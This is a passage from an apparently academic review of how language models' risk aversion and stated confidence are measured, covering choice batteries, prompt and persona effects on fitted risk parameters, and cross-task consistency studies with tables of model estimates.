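The same curvature can more than double the threshold or barely change it, depending on the balance. A researcher who wanted to estimate r from these bets would therefore have to state the balance in the prompt.

The framing with unequal costs can also help distinguish risk aversion from overstated credences. Suppose a chooser with r = 0.5 starts with 5 points, loses 4 for a missed case and loses 1 for screening a healthy patient. This chooser screens at a credence of 16% or higher, compared with 20% for a risk-neutral chooser, because screening avoids the larger loss. With the same 5 points, the chooser accepts the 4-point bet only at 24% or higher. Risk aversion therefore lowers the screening threshold and raises the betting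 threshold, whereas overstated credences would raise both fitted thresholds. Smolin and Wilder have the data for this comparison but do not use it to estimate risk attitude. The comparison would be easier to interpret if the costs were in points, because a model may treat a bare cost ratio as a ratio of utilities, and the curvature of its utility function would then have no effect.

A high threshold for bets could also have nothing to do with risk. The prompt asks whether the model would recommend betting on a patient's kidney disease, and a model might be reluctant to recommend that at any odds.

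In another experiment, the models' choices hardly changed with the payoffs. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct answer, a stated penalty for a wrong one and nothing for abstaining. With a penalty of 10, a risk-neutral model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. Across penalties from 0.1 to 100, the models almost never abstained and their stated confidence barely changed. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67%, but at penalties of 10 or more its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied only 26% of the time.

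Fitting a utility function to these choices would suggest that the models love risk. A habit of answering every question explains the choices better, because even a risk lover should abstain more as the penalty rises. Smolin and Wilder's prompts offered yes and no as ordinary options, which may be why the strongest models they tested responded to the stakes. A researcher should check that choices change with the payoffs before treating a fitted threshold as a measure of risk attitude.

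### What sets the scale of the beliefs

In a choice battery, lotteries with stated chances set the scale for credences. Smolin and Wilder instead use the model's stated probabilities, by assuming that the average report equals z. Their data cannot test this assumption. Suppose that a model's reports double the log-odds of its true credence, s:

log[z/(1−z)] = 2 × log[s/(1−s)]

Substituting this into the equation for decisions gives α + 2β × log[s/(1−s)], which has the same form as before and predicts exactly the same choices, but with different thresholds. If the fitted threshold for the 4-point bet is 0.20, the odds are 1 to 4 on the reported scale and 1 to 2 on the true one, so the model accepts the bet at a true credence of 0.33. A researcher who trusted the reports would call the model risk neutral, but if the model assumed it started with 1 point, its r would be 0.32.

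This ambiguity does not harm prediction, because an observer needs only z and the threshold on the same scale to predict whether the model will screen a patient. Smolin and Wilder start from the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its actions well enough. They also point out that we find it useful to say people have beliefs, even though people give inconsistent answers to differently worded questions.

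The strongest models' thresholds are close to the instructed ones in all three framings. The simplest explanation is that their reports are accurate and they are nearly risk neutral over points. However, the prompts ask for reasoning first and state the thresholds, costs or payoffs as numbers, so a capable model can write down a probability and apply the textbook rule to it. Its decisions would then agree with its reports in these prompts, but perhaps not in ordinary work where nothing leads it to write down a probability. Yamin and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning could teach a model to state systematically distorted probabilities.

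A researcher could separate the two explanations with lotteries, by offering the 4-point bet with chances stated in the prompt, such as 15%, 25% and 35%. A risk-neutral model would accept it at 25%, while the model with r = 0.32 would accept only at 35%. The second result would suggest that the reports were exaggerated, provided that the model starts from the same balance and treats stated and unknown chances alike.

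Evidence also suggests that the stated probability misses part of what drives a choice. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions and predicted when they would abstain. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens and from the model's own rating. In all four models, each measure improved the predictions even when the other was already included. When they altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity to raise its confidence, the model abstained less often. This supports treating confidence as a cause of behaviour, but they also found that both measures captured only part of a richer internal signal.

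### Bets against stated beliefs

For some older models, stated probabilities are not even a good guide to which side of a bet the model will take. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first asked each model how likely each event was. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100, showed it the market's probability and told it to bet so as to maximise either linear or logarithmic utility.

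Risk aversion should affect how much the model bets but not which side it bets on. The model could bet any part of the $100 and keep the rest. For a very small stake, utility is almost linear, so a bet is attractive only if the credence in that side is above its price. A risk-averse bettor with a credence of 0.60 in an event priced at 0.45 should bet on it, though perhaps not much. The students who bet at posted odds had to stake a whole dollar on one side or the other, so the curvature of their utility could change which side they chose.

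The models bet on the side favoured by their stated confidence at most 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models often bet against their own confidence in a majority of cases. The models could generally do the task when they knew the probability. On bets about a fair coin, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the optimal amount under both utility functions, and only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side. The coin bets show that these models could follow the utility function in the prompt, but they don't show what the models' risk attitude would be without it.

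Seeing the market price does not fully explain the mismatch. If a model moved its estimate part of the way toward the price, the estimate would still be on the same side of the price. Random variation could move the estimate to the other side when the two are close, but Pal and colleagues also found bets against confident predictions.

The models also tended to choose the same side under linear and logarithmic utility, with a correlation of about 90%. Pal and colleagues infer that the models' actions agree with each other but not with their stated confidence. The prompt's wording may have contributed to this correlation, because the paper's example prompt for the Metaculus questions illustrates only a bet on Yes. A model that copied the example would choose the same side under both utility functions, whatever its belief.

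Pal and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. The methods for measuring confidence may miss the belief that guides the bet, or the model may have no stable belief to measure. In either case, correcting for risk attitude would not make the bets match the reported confidence. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this problem is smaller in newer models, but they mainly measured how well beliefs rank cases and did not test whether a model bets on the right side of a market price.

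### Training a model to act on its stated belief

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on 200 cases from 20 datasets. They asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone, then presented the same evidence with different costs in eight framings, including bets and insurance. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Stronger prompts helped the larger models. With step-by-step reasoning, the three best models had error rates of 5% to 8%.

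The stated probabilities also changed when the payoffs appeared, although the evidence was the same. Without written reasoning, they moved by 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for sampling noise. A choice battery's correction assumes that the payoffs reveal the credence without changing it. Lotteries cannot detect such a shift because their chances are fixed in the prompt. In Smolin and Wilder's method, a shift that was similar across cases would become part of the fitted threshold, along with any risk aversion. A researcher could check for a shift by asking for the probability again after describing the bet.

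The researchers then fine-tuned each model to keep the probability it had first reported and to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. For models trained to answer without reasoning, the shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points. Decisions also improved, which carried over well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of payoff. When training excluded a whole class of framings, 16% to 43% of decisions in that class still contradicted the stated probability.

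The training rewards risk-neutral choices over the stated costs, so a trained model may need little correction for curvature in the framings it has learned. An r measured in those framings may not apply to unfamiliar bets. The training also treats the probability the model originally reported as the correct belief. If that probability was distorted, the model learns to act on it, and its bets will then agree with its stated probabilities because of the training.

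## Risk aversion measured in twelve models, and how the prompt changes it

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster estimated one risk-aversion parameter for each of twelve language models from choices between investment portfolios. When the prompt stayed the same, the choices were mostly orderly and the estimates precise. Rewording the question cut some estimates by more than half. Other studies found that instructions, personas and the language of the prompt also had large effects. Shifts of this size would badly distort a corrected credence if the lotteries and the event bets used different prompts.

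### Token scores as noisy utilities

Before a language model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities. If u_i is the score of token i and τ is the temperature:

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / sum of exp(u_j/τ) over all tokens j

Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is equivalent to adding random noise to every score and picking the token with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, and its size is proportional to the temperature. Economists call this a random utility model, and Daniel McFadden developed it in 1972 to infer people's utilities from their choices. A researcher studying people sees only their choices and has to assume a distribution for the noise, whereas one studying an open-weight model can read the scores directly and knows the noise that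 sampling adds.

The equivalence holds for any scores, so it does not show that a model has preferences. To conclude that it does, we must also assume that the score of an answer label rises in proportion to the utility of the option it stands for, at the same rate in every question. The model's choices can contradict this assumption.

### From portfolios to one parameter

Each question offers two annual portfolios, labelled A and B, and states the expected return and standard deviation of each. The model answers with one letter. Buchanan and Foster assume that the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is:

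V = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

A model with β = 0 ranks options by expected return alone, and a higher β means more risk aversion. Suppose A has an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B has an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The term in brackets is 136 for A and 1,000 for B, so B's expected return is 4 points higher, but its risk penalty is larger by 864β. The model prefers B if β is below 4/864, or about 0.0046.

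To estimate β, the researchers relate the difference between the two labels' scores to the differences in return and risk:

score of A − score of B = α + κ × (difference in μ) − κβ × (difference in μ² + σ²)

Here κ is choice sensitivity, measured in score units per percentage point of return, and α is any advantage an option gets from being listed first. Dividing the effect of risk by the effect of return gives β. The researchers asked every question in both orders and took half the difference between the two score gaps, which removes α. For the seven open-weight models, they used 680 pairs of portfolios in which the higher return always came with higher risk.

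The developers of the other five models don't release the raw scores, although Google reveals probabilities for the first token of Gemini's answer. For all five, Buchanan and Foster presented 400 pairs in both orders, asked each version 20 times, and fitted the same equation to the choice frequencies by maximum likelihood. They left out answers that were neither A nor B.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024. The others are newer, but none is among the strongest models today. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning first. The next table gives the estimates and the scores on four of the six consistency tests.

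| Model | β | κ | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.63 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.31 | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.48 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
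| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.04 | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.16 | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.49 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.04 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

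All twelve models have a positive β, and the highest is nearly four times the lowest. In the example with returns of 6% and 10%, the estimates imply that Qwen 3 14B takes the riskier portfolio about 67% of the time, while GPT-4o takes the safer one about 69% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen values of β, their estimates came close to both, which suggests the method can recover a known risk attitude.

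### Six tests of consistency

Each test is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect:

- Completeness is the probability that the answer is one of the labels on offer.
- Reflexivity is highest when the same portfolio appears under both labels and each label is equally likely.
- Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio that has both a higher return and less risk.
- Transitivity requires a model that favours A over B and B over C to favour A over C.
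- Continuity requires the preference to pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually changes from worse than a reference to better.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Transitivity was also high except in Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.857, so about one in seven of its chains of preferences formed a cycle. The paper's discussion gives the range as 0.957 to 1.000, which leaves out this score.

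The other low scores concern menu features that should not matter. The reflexivity and irrelevant-option scores are hard to compare between models because both depend on how far apart a model's token scores are. Llama 3.1 8B has the best reflexivity score, but its κ is so small that its token scores barely differ for any pair. Dividing α by κ expresses the average position effect as a return. Being listed first affects Llama 3.1 8B's choices as much as about 4.5 percentage points of expected return. The equivalent for Qwen 3 14B, whose reflexivity score is almost zero, is about 2.2 points.

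#### Option order

Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows position bias between portfolios that differ, which contradicts their claim that it appears only between identical portfolios and so has no economic consequence. In the seven open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. The models picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time when the choice was between more return and less risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. Position therefore matters most near indifference, where the answers are also most informative.

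In a choice battery, the error from a position effect depends on whether both blocks use the same order. Take the battery from earlier, with r = 0.5, a credence of 0.60 and λ = 10, and suppose the model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing whichever option comes first. (The average position effects in the seven open-weight models range in size from 0.17 to 1.38.) If the gamble always comes first, the model's choices imply values of $30 for the 50% lottery and $42 for the event bet. The estimate of r is then 0.42 instead of 0.5, but the corrected credence is 0.61, close to the true 0.60. If the gamble comes first in the lotteries and second in the event bets, both implied values are $30, and the corrected credence is 0.50.

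#### A third option that nobody should choose

The irrelevant-option score, I, can be converted into the factor by which the third portfolio changes the odds between the other two, 2/I − 1. This factor is 5.6 for GPT-4o, enough to turn an even choice into 85% against 15%. It is about 15 for Gemma 4 and only 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are rough because each score is an average over many menus. Sampling error also lowers the scores of the Claude and GPT models, because their choice frequencies come from 50 answers per menu.

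Across the twelve models, the correlation between the scores for position bias and sensitivity to a third option is only about 0.24, although Buchanan and Foster suggest that the two are closely related. They did not re-estimate β with three options, so we don't know whether a third option makes models look more or less risk averse. Until someone finds out, a researcher should keep the number of options the same in both blocks. For example, an option to decline should not appear only in the event bets.

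### Rewording the same question

Buchanan and Foster tried two other wordings with the open-weight models. One listed the options in a compact layout, and the other replaced words with neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". The portfolios stayed the same.

| Model | β, original wording | β, compact layout | β, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
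| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

Ministral is the most risk averse of the seven in the original wording and in the middle of the group in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B is close to risk neutral in the compact layout. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B hardly change. The paper concludes that models from different companies choose different portfolios from the same menu, but for several of these models the wording matters about as much as the choice of model.

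The standard errors don't capture this effect of wording, because they reflect how well the formula fits the answers to one prompt. Ministral's standard error is 0.0003 with the original wording, but changing the wording moved its estimate by more than 20 times that amount. When the researchers kept the wording and drew new pairs of portfolios at random, no model's β changed by more than about 12%.

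When the researchers let four of the models reason before answering, β fell by over 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. The position effect grew in all four. A researcher therefore can't use an r estimated from quick answers to correct bets the model made after reasoning.

### Instructions, personas and languages

Other studies tried to change risk attitude on purpose, which these changes of wording were not meant to do. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small models, all now old, a 13-question survey that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. With a neutral instruction, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 25.6, which counts as average. A cautious instruction lowered its score to 14.7, in the lowest category, and an aggressive one raised it to 42.2, in the highest. Scores changed much less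 for models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in recent models, using a game in which AI companies race each other. In each round, a player chooses safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster and brings a larger immediate payoff, but a winner who has used it often is more likely to lose everything. The prompt gave each company's executive one of six levels of risk tolerance. From the most cautious level to the boldest, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50.5 percentage points in GPT-5-nano, 81.6 in Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 in GPT-5.6 Terra, with four other models in between.

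The 341 people who played an earlier version of the game first took a paid test of risk attitude, and their results had almost no relation to how often they chose unsafe development. Pham and colleagues conclude that a persona works as a strong instruction and is not evidence of a stable risk preference. This is a reasonable account of the persona, but the comparison with people is uneven because nobody told the people to be bold. There is also little evidence here about the risk attitude of a model without a persona.

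*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring r than the survey or the race game, neither of which gives a value for it. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, looked for food at nine locations, where the reward and the danger from a predator both rose with distance. The model knew the rewards but had to learn the chance of an attack from experience. The researchers fitted a utility function with exponent θ, which corresponds to 1 − r. Without a persona, θ averaged 0.65, so r was 0.35. Adding a persona of one or two sentences changed r to 0.67, 0.30 or −0.40, depending on its text.

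The paper labels the persona behind the value of 0.67 "averse", but the persona's text says that the best choice has the highest average payoff and tells the agent to "weigh the gain and the loss evenly". Followed literally, it should produce an r of 0. Two other personas did recommend caution, and with them the model chose the safest location in every round. The fit returned r = 1, the most cautious value the researchers allowed. This is not a real measurement, because always choosing the safest location shows only that the model was at least cautious enough to do so.

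The task also can't fully separate risk aversion from pessimism. A model that expects more attacks will stay near the start even if it is risk neutral, and the task included no lotteries with stated probabilities to tell the two apart. The researchers inferred the model's beliefs from the same choices, using an assumed learning rule with the same starting beliefs for every persona. If a persona made the model more pessimistic initially, part of that pessimism would appear as a higher estimate of r.

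The language of the prompt can also change measured risk aversion. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, to answer lottery questions as survey respondents of a given age, sex, education, income and city. When GPT-4o answered as Nanjing residents, the fitted r was 0.357 with English prompts and 0.951 with Chinese ones. For o1-mini, r barely changed, from 0.229 to 0.250. When the models answered as Hong Kong residents, o1-mini was less risk averse in Chinese, with an r of 0.390 compared with 0.509 in English, while GPT-4o's r stayed near 1.6.

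Song and colleagues suggest that the models handle Chinese less well because they were trained mostly on English. But they used only one translation, so the effect could come from its wording. These values also describe how a model chooses while playing a role, which may differ from how it chooses otherwise.

### What the shifts do to a credence

In the $36 example, the corrected credence is 0.60 if r is 0.5, 0.49 if r is 0.3, and 0.74 if r is 0.7. The table applies the same formula, p = 0.36^(1-r), to the values of r from Okada and colleagues and Song and colleagues. Each row shows the two credences a researcher would infer from the same $36 answer, depending on which prompt's r they used.

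| Model | Change in the prompt | r | Credence from the $36 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | "neutral" persona to "averse" persona | 0.30 → 0.67 | 0.49 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | "neutral" persona to bold persona | 0.30 → −0.40 | 0.49 → 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, Nanjing | English to Chinese | 0.36 → 0.95 | 0.52 → 0.95 |
| o1-mini, Nanjing | English to Chinese | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.45 → 0.46 |
| o1-mini, Hong Kong | English to Chinese | 0.51 → 0.39 | 0.61 → 0.54 |

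GPT-4o's r of 0.951 implies that it would swap a 50% chance of $100 for less than a hundredth of a cent, which is hard to believe. The result is this extreme because the Nanjing lotteries always paid something, and power utility behaves very differently when a gamble can pay nothing. The value may describe choices in those lotteries well and still be useless for the $36 bet. GPT-4o's values for Hong Kong are above 1, where the formula gives no credence.

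The size of the error also depends on the event. A small error in r changes the credence by that error multiplied by −p × ln(p)/(1−r), a factor that is largest when p is about 0.37. If the model accepts $9 for the bet, its credence is 0.30 at r = 0.5, but 0.19 at r = 0.3 and 0.49 at r = 0.7. If it accepts $81, the credences at the same values of r are 0.90, 0.86 and 0.94. Using a risk attitude measured under the wrong prompt therefore causes a much smaller error in the credence for events that the model considers very likely.

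The values of β don't belong in the table. The formula for portfolios is the expected value of x − βx², where x is the return in percent. With β = 0.005 and a return of 10%, relative risk aversion is 0.11 if we count only the return as the chooser's money and 1.22 if we count the whole portfolio. We can't tell from the prompt which figure is right, and both change with the return. To correct event bets, a researcher would have to measure r again with lotteries that pay money.

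### A risk attitude for each prompt?

These results may mean that a model has a definite risk attitude under each prompt, and that the attitude changes with the prompt. The correction could then work as long as the lotteries and the event bets share a prompt. A more sceptical view is that the fitted number describes the prompt and not the model. A curve can fit answers well even if they come from an instruction or a habit, and the fitted number might then not apply even to the next question.

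The stability of β across new portfolios favours the idea that the model has an attitude for each prompt, because the same β predicts answers to questions that were not used to estimate it. Results from some of the personas also support this idea. Okada and colleagues wrote three bold personas in different words, and all three gave an r between −0.40 and −0.46. The model seems to have responded to the meaning of these personas rather than their exact wording.

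In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) treat risk preference as a probability distribution, because small changes in wording can change a model's answer. They had Gemma 2 9B, another old model, make 3,000 choices between gambles, then looked for a pattern in its internal activity that matched its preferences. Adding this pattern made the model's choices riskier, and subtracting it made them more cautious. The pattern also changed how dangerous the model rated everyday events, such as cheating on an exam.

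This suggests that the choices depend on something more general than the format of the question. But a rating of danger is closer to a belief than to a utility, so the pattern may affect both beliefs and utilities. The result also does not show that the pattern is equally strong across prompts.

Some results also support the sceptical view. Using synonyms cut Ministral's β by more than half, though a change of wording should not change an attitude. The persona meant to seek the highest average payoff, which implies risk neutrality, produced strong risk aversion. Pham and colleagues found that changing the story around a game altered a small Qwen model's play when the letter P stood for safe development, but not when Q did. They warn that this model failed a test of whether it understood the game, so its choices may not reflect an attitude to risk.

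Some models' choices don't fit any standard utility function well. Wang and colleagues tried many functions on choices between lotteries, and the best one predicted 94% of new choices by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but only 60% of those by a small DeepSeek reasoning model (chance is 50%). A fitted r for the DeepSeek model would therefore mean little under any prompt.

On balance, the evidence supports a measurable risk attitude for some combinations of model and prompt, provided that the choices are orderly. It does not support treating r as a fixed property of a model, because r also depends on the prompt. The same change in wording changed r a great deal for Ministral and hardly at all for Gemma 4. An r measured for one model and prompt is enough for the correction if it is the same in both blocks.

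A researcher could test that condition by running the whole battery under two personas. Suppose the model's credence is 0.60, and it values the event bet at $48 under a neutral persona, with r = 0.3, and at $69 under a bold one, with r = −0.4. If the lotteries under each persona give these same values of r, the researcher can recover the credence of 0.60 from both answers. Using the neutral r for the bold answer would instead give 0.77. If the corrected credences still differed between the personas, then either the persona changed the belief or r from the lotteries does not apply to the bets.

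The lottery block and the event-bet block can't have identical prompts, because an event bet has to describe the event. A paragraph about a bill in Congress might change a model's risk attitude, just as a persona does. The researcher can check for this by measuring r on the lotteries with and without the same paragraph in front of them, since it has no bearing on the lotteries' chances.

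## Whether risk attitude carries over between drone flight, patient triage and investment

A model's risk attitude may change with the task as well as with the wording of the prompt. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models and 100 people on flying a drone, assessing patients and investing money. Five of the models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks, so caution seems to carry over in some form. But a ranking does not give the value of r that applies to the bets, which a researcher needs to correct a credence.

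### Separating the assessment from the action

In each task, the model rates the danger of the situation from 0 to 100 and also acts. Sun and colleagues treat the rating as the model's belief and study how its actions depend on it:

- In the drone task, the model steers through a grid with walls and a hidden wind. Moving up or down counts as caution and heading straight for the goal counts as boldness. The model rates the danger after the flight.
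- In the triage task, it watches a simulated patient's vital signs change, rates the patient's risk and assigns one of five standard levels of urgency. A more urgent level counts as more cautious.
- In the investment task, it sees recent prices for three assets, rates the market's risk and divides its money among them. Putting less in the most volatile asset counts as more cautious.

The researchers sort the actions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). Triage already has five levels, but for drone flight and investment they use a clustering algorithm to group the behaviour of all the models and people.

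The drone measure is the least convincing of the three because it may partly reflect how a model finds its route. The wind pushes the drone left or right. Moving up or down does not counter the wind, but it can take the drone around walls.

### One curve, two numbers

Sun and colleagues fit an ordered logistic regression to each model in each task. If x is the danger rating divided by 100 and Y is the category of the action, then for k from 1 to 4:

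log-odds of Y ≤ k = θ_k − βx

The four thresholds θ_k set how readily the model chooses each category, and β measures how strongly the model responds to danger. A negative β means the model acts more cautiously as its rating rises. The fitted equation gives an expected category for every rating x. The average of these expected categories from x = 0 to x = 1 (the area under the curve) measures overall caution. It lies between 1 and 5, and a lower number means more caution.

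The next table shows two invented models with the same overall caution.

| Danger rating | Expected category, β = −6 | Expected category, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 80 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Average over all ratings | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The first model is bold when it rates the danger as low and careful when it rates it as high, while the second acts much the same at every rating. The average also includes ratings that a model may never have given, where the curve is an extrapolation.

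### Five stable ranks and one reversal

Each of the six models completed 100 trials per task. Newer versions have since replaced them all. The table ranks the models from 1 (most cautious) to 6 (most aggressive).

| Model | Triage | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
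| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The five models other than Grok 4 are in the same order in all three tasks. Sun and colleagues excluded Grok 4 after seeing the results, which usually exaggerates agreement, but luck is an unlikely explanation here. If the six models were ranked at random in each task, the chance that some group of five would keep the same order in all three is at most 1 in 2,400.

Grok 4's result still matters to anyone working with a seventh model, because nobody can tell in advance whether that model will behave like Grok 4 or like the other five. With all six models included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the other tasks is only 0.33, which is not statistically significant.

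Grok 4 was also the least consistent in its actions. In a separate test with repeated conditions, Sun and colleagues grouped trials with similar danger ratings and counted how often a model chose its most common category. Averaged over the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 99.7% of the time and Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time, with a rate of 66% in triage. Grok 4's reversal could therefore reflect noise or route-finding as well as a change in its attitude to risk.

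The order of responsiveness differed across the tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that responsiveness depends on what the categories mean in each task and how far apart they are. Similarly, a researcher using a choice battery should not assume that choice sensitivity carries over from another task.

The six models also covered a narrower range of caution than the 100 people did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, which may average over many people's preferences. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, and six models are a small sample for judging a range.

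### A stable rank is not a stable value

*How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people's risk attitudes carry over between domains. It used data on nearly 13,000 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who chose five kinds of insurance and decided how to invest their retirement savings. Employees who took more risk than their colleagues in one insurance choice tended to do so in the others, but the link with their investments was much weaker. One risk attitude per person could explain all six choices for just over 30% of employees, but only after an adjustment to the level of risk aversion in each domain that was the same for everyone. This adjustment allows the whole workforce to be more cautious about health than about investments, for example, as long as employees' ranking by risk aversion stays the same.

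Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?*, used insurance choices to test whether households have a stable level of risk aversion, and rejected that hypothesis. Many households were more risk averse when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the models' decision thresholds vary between tasks. We also can't convert their measure of caution into r, because its categories come from the range of behaviour in each task. Category 3 in the drone task may not involve the same amount of risk as category 3 in the investment task, so a model with the same score in both might have a different r in each.

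The benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues contains the values needed to compare rank with r. One part presents gambles in dollars, with no story, and measures the sure sum that each model values as much as the gamble. The next table converts these sums into r, using power utility as before, for two gambles: a 50% chance of $8 and a 50% chance of $400, each otherwise paying nothing. The last two columns show the credence that each r implies if the model accepts 36% of the prize in place of a bet on an event.

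| Model | r, $8 prize | r, $400 prize | Credence using r from $8 | Credence using r from $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
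| Kimi K3 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched at the first sure sum below the gamble's average, so they may be exactly risk neutral. The two orders differ only in two swapped pairs of neighbours. But a researcher who used the small lotteries to correct GLM-5.2's large bets would report a credence of 0.52 instead of the correct 0.68.

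When stakes differ greatly, even the ranking of people by risk aversion can change. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) found in *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?* that households kept their ranking across insurance choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across choices with very different stakes.

A stable ranking of models by caution can still be used to compare their credences. If two models accept $36 for the same bet, the more cautious one, which has the higher r, also has the higher credence. A ranking can also set limits on r. If a model always ranks between two others, and their values for the new task are 0.2 and 0.6, its own r lies between these and its $36 answer implies a credence between 0.44 and 0.66. But a researcher who can measure the other two models in the new task could measure this one too.

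### When the danger rating is the belief

Sun and colleagues say that their method can distinguish a model that misjudges risk from one that prefers it. It can do this only if the danger ratings accurately reflect each model's beliefs and all the models use the rating scale in the same way.

Suppose two models behave identically in every situation, both like the invented model with β = −6, but one always rates the danger 10 points higher. That model takes the same action at a higher stated danger, so its score rises from 3.0 to about 3.3. The method would classify it as more aggressive, although the two models differ only in how they use the scale. If each model uses the scale in its own way consistently across tasks, this difference could also produce a stable ranking.

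The drone ratings have a further weakness: the model gives them after reading a summary of its collisions and remaining battery, so a model that flies boldly and hits more walls may rate the same environment as more dangerous. In the investment task, a model may buy the volatile asset because it expects the price to rise, and a rating of overall market risk does not measure that expectation. Sun and colleagues asked for the trend in each asset but left the answers out of the analysis.

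A belief correction must be able to detect when a stated belief is wrong. Here the analysis starts from the stated belief, so any error in it becomes part of the measured risk attitude. The ratings also aren't credences, because a danger score of 60 is not the probability of any particular event. Smolin and Wilder's predictions across domains use probabilities of definite events, but the scale of those probabilities also comes from the model's reports.

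### From tokens to medicine and autonomy

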